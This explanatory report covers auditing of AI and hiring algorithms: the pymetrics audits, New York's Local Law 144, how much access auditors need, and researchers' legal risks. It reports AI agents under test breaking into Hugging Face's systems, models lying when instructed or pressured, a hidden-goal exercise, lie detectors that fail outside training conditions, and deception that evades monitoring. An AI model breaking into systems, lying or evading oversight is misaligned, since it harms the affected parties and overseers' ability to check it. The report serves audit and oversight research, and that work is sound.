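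Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. To judge whether these rates were high, the researchers used each position's actual rejection rate to calculate how often people would be rejected everywhere if the decisions were independent. As a rough approximation, at the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the chance of four independent rejections is 0.418⁴, or about 3%, and the chance of ten is about one in 6,000. The observed rates exceeded the researchers' more exact baseline for every number of applications they examined.

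The figure for ten applications comes from only 522 people, so 4% is about 21 applicants. The result for four applications is more reliable because it comes from 35,712 people. But 84% of applicants applied to just one pymetrics position, so they could not be rejected repeatedly.

Some applicants may also be rejected repeatedly because they are weaker than others. Ten employers working independently might all turn down the same unsuitable person. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate this from the effect of sharing a vendor, because they have no measure of applicant quality.

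To see what happens without a shared vendor, the researchers reanalysed data from the 2022 experiment and found that the share of applicants rejected by every employer was close to the independent baseline. This doesn't show that real applicants would escape repeated rejection if people made the decisions. The researchers treated fictitious CVs with the same name and a few other shared traits as one person. The experiment's designers had also made the CVs about equally appealing, so there were no consistently weak applicants for employers to reject repeatedly.

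The team also asked pymetrics to run 495 of its models on 1,000 randomly chosen applicants, and received usable results for 939. Even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 models. The researchers then looked only at models for positions that each person might plausibly have sought, judging by where similar applicants had applied. An applicant would need to be assessed by about 25 of these models to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent. This kind of experiment is impossible with human recruiters, who cannot review 1,000 applications for each of 495 jobs, but it requires a vendor willing to run the models.

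### The audit that pymetrics funded

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh et al., 2021) describes an audit of pymetrics that researchers at Northeastern University carried out in summer 2020, five years before the adverse impact findings came out. They tested the company's claim that it checked every model against the four-fifths rule before a client could use it, and the company passed.

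The auditors had white-box access. They read the source code in a blank template and in seven completed projects, each of which had produced a model for a client. The company had picked five of the seven at random from recent work. For one project, the auditors also received the data used to build and test the model.

The auditors found that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also tried to trick the system with manipulated employee data, as a client might do to obtain a biased model, but each time either the checks caught the attempt or the software corrected the bias. The code would not have stopped a careless employee from releasing an untested model. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.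 They were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit", subject to the audit's stated limits.

The company paid for the work through a grant to the university. To protect their independence, the auditors received all the money before delivering their findings, kept their test methods secret from the company, and retained the right to publish unfavourable results after giving it 30 days to fix any problem. They also posted the contract and budget online. The lead auditor had to sign an agreement not to work for a competitor, which the team disclosed on its web page, *Algorithm Audits*. Four of the published paper's eight authors were pymetrics employees, although the paper states that they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. The auditors alone wrote the final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, but removed one section at the company's request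 because it described proprietary technology.

*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022), a critique that lists pymetrics among its keywords, called on the conference that had published the audit to go beyond disclosure in managing conflicts of interest. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* was more positive. It judged the audit much more thorough than the one HireVue had commissioned, and noted that the Northeastern researchers, unlike a consultancy, did not depend on such contracts for their living. It also said that the audit gave no bias statistics for the finished models.

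The published documents contain no evidence that the money changed the auditors' findings. The agreed scope had a more visible effect because it determined what they examined. Before starting, the auditors agreed not to challenge the choice of the four-fifths rule or to examine combined groups such as Black women. They did not ask whether the games predicted success at work. Most importantly, they did not audit the company's yearly checks on models already in use.

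That last exclusion helps explain how a company could pass in 2021 and have 82 positions with adverse impact in the later study. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on past players, typically more than 10,000, with equal proportions from each racial group. The people who later applied for a particular job could differ from that group in where they lived, what work they wanted and how they played, so a model could pass the test and still produce a ratio below 0.8 among real applicants.

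The auditors recognised this risk but were reassured because the company said it checked its models after release and replaced any that failed. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) also said it conducted "frequent checks" on models in use. The records from 2018 to 2022 show that some models had adverse impact anyway, but they do not show whether the company's checks missed these models or found them late.

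The 2021 team read pymetrics' code but did not study the outcomes of applicants across the company's clients. The 2026 team had those outcomes but could not inspect how pymetrics built its models. The 2021 team wrote that the company's process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule". This fairly summarizes the tests before release, but an employer could easily take it as a promise about its own applicants.

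### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Under the law, employers that use an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring decisions must commission an independent bias audit, publish the results, and tell applicants that they use such a tool. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by race and sex.

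The city's guidance allows a vendor to give an auditor records from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the official worked example appears to merge all these records before calculating the ratios. An audit that merged the pymetrics records this way would report a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and miss all 82 positions with adverse impact.

Pooling does help when a small employer has only a few dozen applicants for a job, which is too few to distinguish bias from chance, as in the smaller version of the finance example. An auditor could report results separately for each position that has enough applicants and pool only the rest. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors and regulators measure adverse impact for each position.

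Even an accurate audit may not lead to a fix, because the law does not require an employer to correct or abandon a biased tool. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaching the audit requirement, although it might still face a discrimination claim. The law's designers relied on publicity to change behavior.

Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, found only about 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit. The research ended in January 2024, about six months after the law took effect, so the number may have risen since. The report, based on interviews with auditors and other experts, concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer.

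The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its software "substantially assists" a decision, and if it decides the software does not, it has no audit to publish. Bommasani and colleagues cite research by Wright and others that calls this "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company uses no such tool, considers itself exempt or is ignoring the law.

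One of Groves' interviewees blamed lobbying by large employment companies for narrowing the law's scope. During drafting, the duty to arrange an audit also moved from the vendors that build the tools to the employers that use them.

The law gave auditors a standard test, and some told Groves that it had led companies to adopt wider safeguards. But auditors still struggled to obtain the data they needed, even when an employer had hired them to meet a legal requirement.

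## How much access a credible audit needs

The two pymetrics audits reached different conclusions partly because one team read the company's code and the other studied its applicants' results. Auditors' access limits what they can credibly claim, and that access depends on the vendor or, in some places, the law.

### Levels of access

Although arguments about access usually concern the model, access to documents and records also matters. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call this "outside-the-box" access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The table uses their categories and adds one for ordinary public use.

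| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | The finished product, through a normal account | What a customer received on a given day |
| Black-box | Many inputs and outputs, usually through an API | Error rates and gaps on the inputs tested |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each word | How close the model came to a different answer |
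| White-box | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its internal calculations and the ability to retrain it | Whether the model has abilities or biases that ordinary questions don't reveal |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, internal test results, logs of real use | Where a fault came from and whom it affected |

Black-box access is often enough to prove that a fault exists, because the auditor needs to find only one clear failure, but showing that a fault is absent is much harder. If an auditor sends 1,000 randomly chosen inputs and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. For a product that handles ten million requests a day, that would mean 30,000 failures a day. This limit holds only for requests like the ones the auditor sent.

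In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that auditors should have at least black-box access. It provides direct evidence about the system under audit, works regardless of the system's internal design, and lets the auditor test situations that have not yet arisen in practice. It also exposes less of the vendor's confidential information than deeper access would.

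Casper and colleagues agree that querying a system is useful, but they list problems that queries tend to miss. Some failures occur only on unusual inputs that no standard test set contains. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. An auditor who sees only outputs can't tell whether a model behaves well or a separate filter is removing its bad answers. With white-box access, the auditor can use the model's internal calculations to search for failures, and can retrain a copy to check for harmful abilities that the model doesn't normally display.

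Google took the opposite view in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act. The company said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than "direct access to source code", and gave testing of inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Recent experiments suggest that the access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

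### Experiments on access, data and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how access to the model's internals, the number of queries, and computing power affect an audit. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns one audit task from examples with known answers.

The researchers varied how much of the audited model the probe could see. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's answer. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities behind that answer. Further levels added the model's hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of its calculation, one at a time, starting with the one closest to the output. The researchers measured computing power by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the probe. They ran every combination of the three resources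 64 times.

| | Fairness gap | Altered evidence | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | Does the reported response belong to the query the auditor sent? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
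| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and computing power | Access | Access |

More queries reduced the average error of the fairness gap estimate by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe was fairly large. A larger probe reduced the error by 2 to 10 points, while more access reduced it by only 1 to 3. The small effect of access makes sense because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can see without internal access.

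For the other two tasks, the score was the chance that the probe would rate a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

A probe that had access only to the classifiers' yes-or-no predictions could not detect altered evidence, scoring about 0.5 however many queries or parameters it had. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, adding access to the raw score increased the probe's score by 0.08. Adding the last hidden layer increased it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05. These gains brought the average to only about 0.69, so even a probe with full access was often wrong when it had little data. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

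In the lie detection task, the language models had answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise got right. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the average score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 it reached with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts. With that layer and 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98.

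Access mattered more for some models than others. The probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral when it had only the reply text, so a rule that grants enough access to audit one model could grant too little for another.

The detectors were much worse at recognising kinds of lies they had not trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, a model lied by giving a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions, and the detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training data often made performance on new kinds of lies slightly worse, perhaps because the detectors had learned to recognise the instruction to lie rather than lying itself. An auditor with full access could therefore pass a model by relying on a detector that doesn't work outside the laboratory.

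The fairness and altered-evidence results come from tiny classifiers with five inputs and three hidden layers, which the researchers trained on synthetic data. Commercial products are far larger, and their inputs are photographs, speech or CVs. The researchers also trained each of these probes on over a thousand similar models with known answers, which a real auditor rarely has. Many of the published charts show whichever of the 64 runs did best on the test data, but a real auditor wouldn't know which run that was. The general pattern is plausible, but the exact numbers are not a sound basis for setting access rules for commercial products.

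The experiments also didn't test the value of access to weights, training data or company documents. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which teams looked for a hidden goal in a language model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team with only API access did not.

### How many queries a fairness audit needs

Simple arithmetic shows why data matters so much for fairness. Suppose an auditor sends *n* queries for each of two groups and compares the shares that get a favourable answer, *p*₁ and *p*₂. The 95% margin of error on the gap is:

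margin = 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

If both shares are near 50%, the part in square brackets is 0.5/*n*. For a margin of 5 percentage points, or 0.05:

*n* = 0.5 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 770

The auditor needs about 770 queries per group, or 1,540 in total. The number depends on the precision required and on how common favourable answers are:

| Margin of error on the gap | Queries per group, rates near 50% | Queries per group, rates near 10% |
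|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 190 | 70 |
| 5 points | 770 | 280 |
| 2 points | 4,800 | 1,700 |

Many of the gaps in the recent hiring studies were between 1 and 3 points, so a 5-point margin would be too wide to detect them. Comparing combinations of race and sex also multiplies the number of queries needed, because each subgroup needs its own.

The formula assumes that the two groups' inputs are unrelated. Paired experiments need fewer inputs. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 pairs of CVs, the tool treated both versions alike in 94% of pairs. At that rate, about 90 pairs would give a margin of error of 5 percentage points, compared with roughly 540 CVs per group without pairing.

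Seeing a model's hidden layers doesn't change this calculation. A vendor can therefore prevent a precise fairness audit without refusing access outright, by limiting how many queries an outsider can send.

### The frontier auditing proposal

Checking whether a company follows its own safety rules takes much more access than querying its models. For developers of the most advanced models, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which describe how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions.

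| Assurance | Time and access | Rough cost | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
| Moderate | Months; grey-box access, logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
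| High | Several years; white-box access, authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
| Very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The proposal recommends limited assurance as a minimum for advanced AI in general and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It described the two higher levels as not yet feasible as of January 2026. Its cost figures are loose estimates, and several of its authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments.

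The proposal is a better guide to what auditors can conclude about a company than to what an outside academic can do. The ACLU tested Rekognition for $12.33 and did not need Amazon's cooperation. An audit at even the lowest of the four levels would cost tens of thousands of times as much and require the company's consent. High assurance would also require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit, as in the Gujarat pollution trial.

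### Why vendors resist

Vendors' main concern about giving auditors access is trade secrets. A model's internals can reveal expensive research, and an auditor who works for several companies might carry ideas from one to another. Training data and logs may also contain personal information that privacy law forbids a company to share. If someone copies a model's weights, they can run it without the vendor's filters or monitoring.

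According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two leading AI companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen. Black-box access isn't completely safe either. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used ordinary queries to extract training data or train other models to imitate the original.

An auditor can study a model without being able to copy it. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any test on the model through a system that prevents copying. In their comparison of auditing techniques, this arrangement allows everything that full white-box access does except copying the model.

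Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from company mergers called "clean rooms", in which a separate team examines confidential material in an isolated environment. The technology for doing this with AI is less mature. The organisation OpenMined has tested software for confidential evaluations with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

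Even when auditors work on secure computers, what they may publish still has to be decided. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies, and that a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions. Both companies also publicly supported evaluators' editorial independence.

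AI companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The measures under discussion included having company employees observe evaluators at work and preventing evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Another person told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can be something the company considers a trade secret. Protecting the secret then weakens the published audit.

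### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to investigate. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the narrow terms of the investigation.

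The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked on seven agreed questions, including one OpenAI added. The agreement excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and what OpenAI planned to do about the problem. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits.

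They also couldn't query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. So they could study records of what the agents had done but not test whether the model would do it again.

In some respects, OpenAI gave more access than the original agreement required. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the researchers back twice after they raised questions about the data. It gradually expanded their collection from about 285 transcripts of agents' work to about 1,300, which covered most of the relevant activity. METR called the exercise an "excellent precedent" and said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. But METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions.

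According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would require running all the models involved and reproducing the behavior, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for similar incidents. The researchers received extensive transcripts and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not run the main model, and the effects of training were outside the scope of their investigation. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did over a few days in July, but it can't show whether OpenAI fixed the cause.

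### Systems that change during an audit

Even with good access, an auditor can reach a false conclusion if the vendor updates the model during the study. Suppose the auditor tests recordings from one group of speakers in the first week and from another group in the second, and an update between the two tests cuts the error rate for everyone from 15% to 10%. The results will show a 5-point gap between the groups, although each version of the model is equally accurate for both.

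Mixing both groups' recordings in every batch avoids this mistake, because any update then affects both groups. The auditor can also resend a small fixed set of inputs throughout the study. If the answers suddenly change by more than they normally vary, the vendor has probably altered something.

Once a vendor withdraws a model, nobody can repeat the measurement, as happened with the main model in the Hugging Face inquiry. Other people can still check the analysis if the auditor has saved the inputs, outputs, dates and version numbers, but they can't check whether the auditor ran the test properly or try a question the auditor forgot to ask.

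A product can also change while its underlying model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues note that a vendor may alter the hidden instructions, filters, search tools or rules that decide which of several models answers a request. They want auditors to confirm that they tested the version customers use, and to state the conditions under which their findings stop being valid. The proposal also calls for test environments that the vendor cannot observe, partly because companies can game tests.

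Testing a model apart from its product causes similar problems. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a workplace mental health chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The system retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines, another company's software classifies the situation as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply on that basis. The employee's moment of stress leads to a formal report. An auditor who tested only the language model would find nothing wrong, since it responded sensibly to the information it received.

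An auditor testing the complete chatbot with black-box access would find the fault but couldn't tell whether the retrieved messages, the crisis detector or the language model caused it. Different companies may control each of these, so the auditor might report the fault to a company that can't fix it.

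## Legal risks and legal rights of outside auditors

Outsiders who audit a product without the vendor's consent usually test it as ordinary customers, under the vendor's terms. In the United States, the vendor can sue them for computer misuse, breach of contract or copyright violation, or close their accounts. No general US law gives researchers a right to test a commercial AI product or see its records. European Union law gives researchers a right to data, but only from the largest online platforms and search engines.

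### Computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and a company can sue if the access cost it at least $5,000 in a year. For decades it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms of service counted as unauthorized access. This worried auditors because paired experiments often need fake profiles, which many websites forbid.

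Christian Sandvig, who helped propose algorithm audits in 2014, and several colleagues sued the US government over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Two of them, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove of Northeastern University, planned to create fictitious employers and job seekers on hiring websites to test the sites' algorithms for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal trial court in Washington held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms was not a crime under the act. It then dismissed the case as moot, without deciding whether the First Amendment protects such research. The ruling does not bind other courts or stop a website from suing for breach of contract.

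The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The justices ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database and his motive was irrelevant. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorized access only by entering files or databases that are off limits to them. The Court did not decide whether a contract or written policy can put something off limits, or only a technical barrier such as a password.

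An auditor who pays for an API and sends it ordinary requests faces fairly little legal risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), even if the terms forbid the research. The law is less clear on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules. A vendor could argue that a jailbreak bypasses a technical barrier, while the auditor could answer that it is only text typed into a box meant for text. Opening a new account after a ban is riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had violated the CFAA by continuing to collect data from Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter.

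The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing, and it covers only the search for security flaws. Testing whether a speech recognition service makes more errors for Black speakers may not count as security research. HackerOne, which runs programs for researchers to report security flaws to vendors, asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026).

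### Breach of contract

A vendor can still enforce its terms when the CFAA doesn't apply. LinkedIn spent years in court against hiQ, a company that used software to collect ("scrape") data from public LinkedIn profiles. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that scraping public pages probably did not violate the CFAA, but later that year the trial court ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ was a business, but ordinary contract law does not exempt universities.

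*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. It found evidence of an appeals process for suspended users at only three of the seven. The terms of popular systems prohibited many of the methods that researchers use to find flaws, such as jailbreaking a model or prompting it to produce hate speech. Meta's Llama 2 licence also ended a user's rights if the user relied on the model's outputs in an intellectual property lawsuit.

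Most audits of error rates use harmless inputs and would not break rules of this kind. But an auditor testing whether a chatbot insults one ethnic group more readily than another may have to try to make it produce insults. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, lets the company suspend or end a user's access if it suspects a violation. Monitoring software may not reliably distinguish an auditor's thousand hostile prompts from an abuser's.

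### Copyright and technical protections

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which can include software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. An existing exemption protects good-faith software security research.

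In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a similar exemption for research into bias in generative AI. It would have let researchers bypass access controls on AI platforms and share their findings and techniques, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency supported an exemption modelled on the one for security research, but the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against it.

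Perlmutter's reason was that the problems researchers described "arise from third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. That fairly describes account bans, since a vendor doesn't need copyright law to close an account and an exemption would not have reopened any. The refusal is not a finding that auditors break the law, but it leaves them without the express protection that security researchers have. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register stresses that a denial reflects the statute's legal and evidentiary tests and not a judgement on the value of the research.

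According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Register of Copyrights plans to recommend keeping every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which needs a fuller review. The security research exemption should therefore continue until October 2030. The office has grouped the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes and will take comments until March 22, 2027. Petitions for this round closed in August 2026, so anyone who missed that date will have to wait for the next one.

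### What companies have done to researchers

The best-documented actions against outside researchers involve social media platforms. Ad Observatory, a project at New York University, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political adverts Facebook showed them. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020. In August 2021 it disabled their personal accounts and cut off their access to its advert archive and other research tools, which also disrupted their work on unrelated topics.

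Facebook said that the extension collected data about people who had not agreed to it, and that a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order required the company to protect privacy. The researchers replied that the accounts in question belonged to advertisers. An FTC official then wrote to Facebook that the order allowed it to make exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Because Facebook controlled the researchers' own accounts, it could disable them without proving its case to a judge.

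In July 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that had published reports on hate speech and disinformation on the platform. According to Kolodny's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*, X accused the group of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. X's legal claims included breach of contract, because CCDH had scraped posts, and violation of the CFAA, because it had used somebody else's login to reach X data held by an analytics company. X wanted tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising.

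A federal judge in California dismissed X's suit against CCDH on March 25, 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X's case was weak because the losses it claimed came from what CCDH had published, not from the scraping. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, and the ACLU had made a similar argument to the court, saying that companies should not be able to use contract claims to recover damages for harm to their reputation.

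The decision gives auditors who publish criticism only limited protection. X appealed, and the judge relied partly on a California law against lawsuits that aim to silence speech, which not every state can match. Companies can also rewrite their terms to make damages easier to claim. In November 2024, X's terms set damages in advance at $15,000 per million posts for anyone who views more than a million in a day, so X would not have to prove a loss.

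The documented penalty that AI developers impose on outside researchers is the account ban. Longpre and colleagues know of suspensions during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check the number of suspensions or the companies' reasons. They do describe the case of their co-author Reid Southen, an artist who showed with Gary Marcus that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce scenes from films. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation.

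Being banned cost hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if a user knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking its product to obtain evidence, as part of its argument for dismissing claims. OpenAI was defending itself and not suing a researcher, but a developer might describe an audit it dislikes in the same way.

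### How far the risk deters research

Researchers say that fear of bans and lawsuits stops far more work than the bans and lawsuits themselves. The evidence comes mostly from their own reports. Longpre and colleagues drew on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. Some researchers chose safer topics, such as testing text when images might have revealed more serious problems. Others shared findings only with close contacts, or waited to see what happened to whoever published first. Much of the research focused on Llama models, which anyone could download and test without risking an account ban.

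The authors call this sample imperfect. It includes only people who went ahead with safety research, so it misses anyone who gave up, and it comes from people campaigning for a change in the rules. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection. HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024), a submission to the Copyright Office from the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics, cites the number of signatures as evidence of a "high likelihood of chilling effect". The signatures show that the concern is widespread, but nobody has counted the audits that researchers abandoned. Llama's popularity also has other explanations, such as the deeper access that a downloaded model gives.

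The legal risk is probably greater for some auditors than for others. The ACLU could defend itself when it tested Amazon's face recognition service, and Amazon responded with blog posts. A doctoral student whose thesis depends on an API account has more to lose from a ban, and a university's lawyers may advise against a project even if they could probably defend it successfully in court.

### The safe harbor proposal

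A safe harbor is a promise or rule that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans. Software companies have offered safe harbors to security researchers for years. Longpre and colleagues propose that AI developers extend this protection to research into any flaw in a model, including outputs that the usage policy forbids.

The legal part is a promise by the company not to sue researchers. The company would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms that prohibit the work. If somebody else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith. In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company listed, avoid harming users, stop if they found other people's data, and follow rules on reporting flaws before publication.

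The technical part covers accounts because a promise not to sue would not have helped Southen. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers who follow the rules. It would explain suspensions, offer an appeal and restore any account it had closed by mistake. It would also agree not to use possible harm to its interests as a reason to restrict research.

The hardest question is who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. When Longpre and colleagues wrote, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbors for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" to judge this. Longpre and colleagues consider that discretion the most important thing to change, since a company could withdraw protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it. They want protection from lawsuits to depend on the researcher's conduct, which a court could assess afterwards, rather than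 on credentials.

That approach works less well for account bans, because automated systems close accounts within minutes or days, long before any court could examine the auditor's conduct. The paper suggests that universities, non-profit groups or a US government program that shares computing resources with researchers could approve auditors in advance. Each organisation would get its own access keys and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. Alternatively, companies could keep control over access but run an open appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers.

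Both versions have drawbacks. A university that must answer for misuse may approve only cautious projects, and companies could choose partners unlikely to criticise them, as the paper warns. Appeals help people without an institution behind them, such as artists and journalists, but only after a ban has interrupted their work.

### Companies' objections and what they have adopted

Developers mainly object that they can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker, since both may send the same prompts. An exemption that any user could claim would weaken the monitoring meant to stop misuse. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protections they propose would apply only to people who could later justify what they did, so criminals would gain nothing. This answer is convincing for lawsuits but less so for account access, because a person who extracts instructions for a weapon still has them even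 if the company later rejects the excuse.

Companies also worry about privacy, as Facebook did, and about rivals who might copy a model under the pretense of research. To address these concerns, Brundage and colleagues propose protecting only auditors who avoid taking sensitive information and can show, if a dispute arises, that they followed the published rules. A company's promise of protection can't make a crime legal. Generating certain images is illegal in some places, even as a test, and only a government can protect researchers from prosecution.

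Companies have only partly adopted the 2024 proposal. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", though the proposal's authors found the scope somewhat unclear. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a Stanford HAI brief by several of the same authors, still concluded that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection. Longpre and Appel (2025) then offered developers legal wording to copy in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

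In January 2026 HackerOne published its own safe harbor, which companies can adopt and advertise on their HackerOne profile. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research and to support researchers whom others sue over authorized work. HackerOne requires that researchers use their findings mainly to promote the safety or security of the AI system or of "those who use" it. A job applicant whom a hiring tool rejects is arguably not one of its users, so an audit meant to protect applicants may not qualify. The promise also covers only the adopting company's systems. If a hiring vendor adopts it but builds on another company's language model, that other company can still ban the auditor.

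The largest developers have kept more control over outside testing. CyberScoop reported in January 2026 that OpenAI chose the outside testers in its network from applicants and commissioned their work. Anthropic's disclosure policy defined good-faith research as testing information systems solely to identify a reportable vulnerability, which hardly fits a study of racial bias. Anthropic said that it fully supported researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities and asked only to coordinate the timing. These terms protect people who find security holes, but they give much less assurance to academics measuring gaps in error rates.

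### New state laws and paid audits

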